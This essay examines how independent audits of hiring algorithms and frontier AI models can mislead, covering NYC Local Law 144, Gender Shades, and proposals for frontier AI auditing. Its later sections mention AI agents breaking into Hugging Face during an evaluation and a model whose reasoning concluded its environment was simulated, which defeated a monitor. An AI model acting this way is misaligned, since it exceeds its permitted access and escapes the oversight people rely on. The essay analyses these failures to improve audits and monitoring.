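HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its assessments, and in January 2021 it announced that, according to the audit, they worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. The audit had covered only ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers, but HireVue applied the finding to its assessments in general. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit, objected that it hadn't examined the features critics were worried about, such as the analysis of applicants' faces. When HireVue announced the result, it also said it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments.

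Pymetrics, which screened job applicants with computer games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its software and let them read the source code, which is much more access than most auditors get. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report that the software checked its models against the four-fifths rule, as the company had claimed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The audit tested whether the company did what it said it did, not whether people who did well in the games also did well on the job. An employer who heard that university researchers had confirmed the fairness checks could easily assume they had also confirmed that the games predict job performance.

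Payment doesn't make either finding false, and somebody has to pay auditors. The larger problem is that a company can choose whom to pay. Suppose five honest auditors would each pick their own measures, and a program has an independent 30% chance of passing with each of them. The chance that at least one would pass it is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If the company can find out beforehand which auditor would give it a pass, it can hire only that one, and the public will see a pass even though nobody has lied.

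*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that a completed audit shields a company from scrutiny, because regulators may conclude that they don't need to investigate further. This is plausible, but the essay offers little measurement to support it. The argument also applies less to audits that the company doesn't control.

### What New York City makes employers measure

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* takes some of these choices away from companies. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered hiring tool have had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary, and notify applicants. DCWP's *AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* explains that a business that uses or develops the tool can't audit it. The employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor.

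*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires auditors to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An auditor who followed only these rules would catch the invented program that selected all the men in one racial group and all the women in the other. But the rules don't require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool selects good workers.

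*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law lets the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may leave out data from particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The rules also give an example in which a vendor supplies data from several employers, so an employer whose own ratio is 0.6 could publish a pooled ratio of 0.9.

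The law has no pass mark. In another example from the rules, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far below four-fifths. The employer has still met the requirement to measure bias, and according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result. Other laws may still apply.

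### Categories under 2%

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists this option among the changes that followed public comments from employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups.

The rules' main example has 2,571 applicants of known sex, so the exclusion can be used for categories of 51 people or fewer. Three of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity are that small.

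| Category | Applicants | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The ratio of 0.789 is the only one below four-fifths in the example. An auditor who used the exclusion would publish 11 ratios for combined categories, all above four-fifths.

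Caution about such a small category is statistically justified. The imaginary employer selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules also require the summary to justify the exclusion and give the category's size and selection rate, so a determined reader can calculate the missing ratio. For small groups, it would be better to pool several years of data until there are enough people to measure, and to publish the ratio with its margin of error.

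In the example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. They are about 9% of everyone assessed and outnumber Native American applicants six to one, but no ratio includes them. The summary only has to state how many there are.

### An employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city defines this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave the score slightly less weight could use the same program without an audit.

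Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied the effect of this in *Null Compliance* (2024). About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have sent notices by email. It might also have done an audit and chosen to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. A central collection of audits would help, but the city doesn't keep one.

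Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers' freedom to opt out may explain that. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools privately, and 60 get ratios of at least 0.8. If 30% of those 60 publish, and 3% of the other 40 do, then

share of published audits at 0.8 or above = 18 / (18 + 1.2) ≈ 94%

although the true share is 60%. The same selection could affect safety evaluations if developers publish voluntary outside tests mainly when they go well.

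Employers have reasons not to publish their audit results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognize claims based on discriminatory effects, even without intent. That makes publishing a ratio of 0.6 riskier for an employer. But as National Law Review points out, an employer that never tests its tool may be liable for a disparity it didn't know about. The amendment could therefore encourage employers to audit their tools privately and discourage them from publishing the results.

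### The city's own checks

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and that three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency responsible. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

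The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving auditors' independence and the data they used. Although these potential violations were unproven, the gap suggests that the city's reviewers weren't looking closely. They hadn't used their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

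All 32 companies the city reviewed had already published audits, so it checked none of the employers that had published nothing. Even a perfect review of those 32 would not have addressed null compliance.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the agency agreed to adopt 10 of 13 recommendations fully and one partially. It declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls are misrouted and applicants rarely know whether a tool is covered.

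Enforcement may have improved since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and more money. But the agency also enforces many other laws, so more resources alone won't ensure that somebody checks hiring tools.

The law has still achieved something, since there were almost no public audits of these tools before it and employers now have a reason to ask vendors for one. But its results are a warning about mandates that specify the calculations while letting the people being tested decide what is covered.

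### Audits that led to better products

The best evidence that audits can work comes from *Gender Shades*, which no company commissioned. In August 2018, after the public criticism, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the face-analysis products from that audit. All three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps in accuracy between groups.

| Product | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, 2018 |
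|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* hadn't named. In 2018, Amazon's error rate for darker women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, both higher than that year's rate for any company *Gender Shades* had named.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved by just as much from a worse start. The retest also used the same photographs, and the named companies knew what kind of test they had failed, so some of the improvement could be specific to that test. Still, the error rate fell from 35% to 4% in little more than a year, after a public finding about that group, which is good evidence that publicity helped.

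The researchers chose the groups and the measure themselves, named the companies, and could repeat the test without permission because the products were on sale. Outsiders can do the same with a released chatbot, but not with an unreleased model or one that only the developer's staff use. A developer most needs a second opinion on those models before it acts.

### What a "low risk" rating rests on

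A developer that rates a model's risk as low in a system card is drawing a conclusion from several kinds of evidence. It may argue that the model can't do the worst kinds of harm, that the model tends not to try, or that safeguards would stop it. The developer also decides how much evidence is enough. For GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, the developer can make only the last two arguments.

Redwood Research, which works on control evaluations, argued in 2026 that current alignment assessments are weak evidence of low risk. How weak they are depends on how often a dangerous model would pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model would do serious harm in some realistic situation. Suppose also that a safe model always passes, and that the assessment catches a dangerous one with probability d. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

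0.10 × (1 − d) / [0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90]

| Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

A pass makes the danger about nine times less likely if the assessment catches it 90% of the time, but hardly changes the likelihood if the catch rate is 30%, however many prompts the assessment contains.

Nobody knows what share of the faults in frontier models auditors catch. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it, as Marks and colleagues did, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training. Audits have missed at least one serious problem, since Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as that of Claude Mythos 5. One miss isn't enough to estimate the catch rate, but it is some evidence that the rate isn't high.

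Safeguards can compensate for a poor catch rate if they don't fail for the same reasons as the model. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident did not meet this condition, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated.

Developers can reply that a rating never depends on alignment tests alone. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which watch a run and can block it, reliably caught the behavior from these incidents. This is a reason to think the risk is lower than the failed audits alone suggest. But Anthropic tested the monitors on incidents it already knew about. It also concedes a large part of Redwood's case by accepting that building alignment tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

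### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because testing only a released model can miss risks elsewhere.

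The proposal has four assurance levels, so that people can tell how much an audit establishes:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More about company-wide risks, using more confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | A near-term goal for leading developers |
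| AAL-3 | Still more, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

The last row means no audit available today can rule out serious deception by the developer. An AAL-1 audit can still be useful, but its readers have to trust much of what the developer told the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also propose remedies for the problems that arose with hiring audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and another body would check the auditors. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of only confirming the company's. A finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they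 stopped being true. The Amsterdam register entry for Smart Check, by contrast, was still online two years after the pilot.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if developers had to buy more audits. This makes the plan for independent checks on auditors more important, though it isn't a reason to reject the proposal. The hardest unsolved problem is how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit. The paper calls for new ways to do this, but nobody has shown which would work.

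### What auditors get to see

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders very different terms for investigating their 2026 incidents. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

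Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. These terms are much better, but generous access does not itself establish any result, and Anthropic still chose the investigator and negotiated the contract.

METR's involvement was useful before its investigation began, because having to show its records to an outsider gives a company a strong reason to check them again. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe.

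How much access to a model helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating fairness gaps. They then built an audit of 1,500 small classifiers in which the developer sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. In that audit, access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. This makes sense because an early layer still contains a lot of information about the input, while a "yes" or "no" could have come from almost any application.

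They also trained lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, was crucial, while extra data and computing power helped a little. More access did not always help the detectors catch kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training, so an auditor can't assume that full access will reveal an unfamiliar kind of deception.

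The researchers knew the right answers in these controlled experiments, but real auditors usually don't. Auditors should negotiate for the access their question requires. One who is measuring differences between groups may do better with permission to run many queries than with the model's weights, but one who suspects that the company is substituting answers needs to see inside the model.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

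Illinois has gone furthest toward mandatory audits of frontier developers. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, so the requirement will produce no findings before then.

California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and an earlier law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that this term is defined narrowly, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack, which began during an evaluation, did not have to be reported. A developer can therefore have a serious failure during a test and not have to report it to the state, even when the test reaches real systems.

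Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code. It has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. This solves the problem of the company choosing its own auditor, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to audit every model each year.

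State laws may not last in their present form. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a draft federal bill published in June 2026 would stop states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Whether that would block a requirement to audit developers could depend on what counts as regulating development. Other federal proposals would introduce audit requirements.

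Anthropic and OpenAI have also gone beyond these laws by pledging to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. No law required Anthropic's agreement with METR. Such arrangements can provide deeper access sooner than legislation can. But the company can usually change the terms or decline to renew them, and an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may be reluctant to risk losing it. Goyal and colleagues describe a tradeoff between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Having both would help, since the outside auditors could check whether the embedded evaluators' public findings fit what they see in the released product.

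### How to word a finding

Even a perfectly independent audit will mislead people if it reports only "passed". The report should state the outcome, the inputs, the version, the setting, the auditor's access, and the smallest failure rate the test could be expected to detect.

Take an invented test in which an auditor runs a model on 6,000 independent coding tasks and finds no failures. The auditor has also planted some failures in other transcripts, and the grader caught 80% of them. The test is therefore equivalent to about 6,000 × 0.8 = 4,800 tasks with a perfect grader, and the rule of three gives

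3 / 4,800 ≈ 1 in 1,600

If failures were at least that common, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding one.

A disparity audit should similarly state the smallest gap it could detect. With ordinary sampling balanced across groups, Hartmann and colleagues needed 452 queries to estimate a gap in a hate-speech detector to within 0.05, and 5,956 to estimate it to within 0.02. An auditor who ran only 452 queries shouldn't report "no difference", because the audit could easily have missed a gap of 0.04.

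Companies and journalists will shorten any long statement, so the opening lines should include the main limit. For the coding test, the auditor could write:

> In 6,000 simulated coding tasks, the auditor found no case in which the March 3 version of the model deleted or changed data without the user's permission. The test had about a 95% chance of finding this behavior if it occurs in at least 1 in 1,600 such tasks, and could easily have missed it at a lower rate. The auditor drew the tasks at random from requests that the developer's employees made in January and February, nearly all in English. The model had the same instructions, tools and safeguards that customers get, and each run lasted up to two hours. The auditor could read the model's actions and written reasoning but not its internal activations. The developer paid for the audit and supplied the records, and could correct factual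 errors but not block publication. This finding does not cover deliberate attacks, longer runs or other kinds of harm. It lapses when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and no later than September 3.
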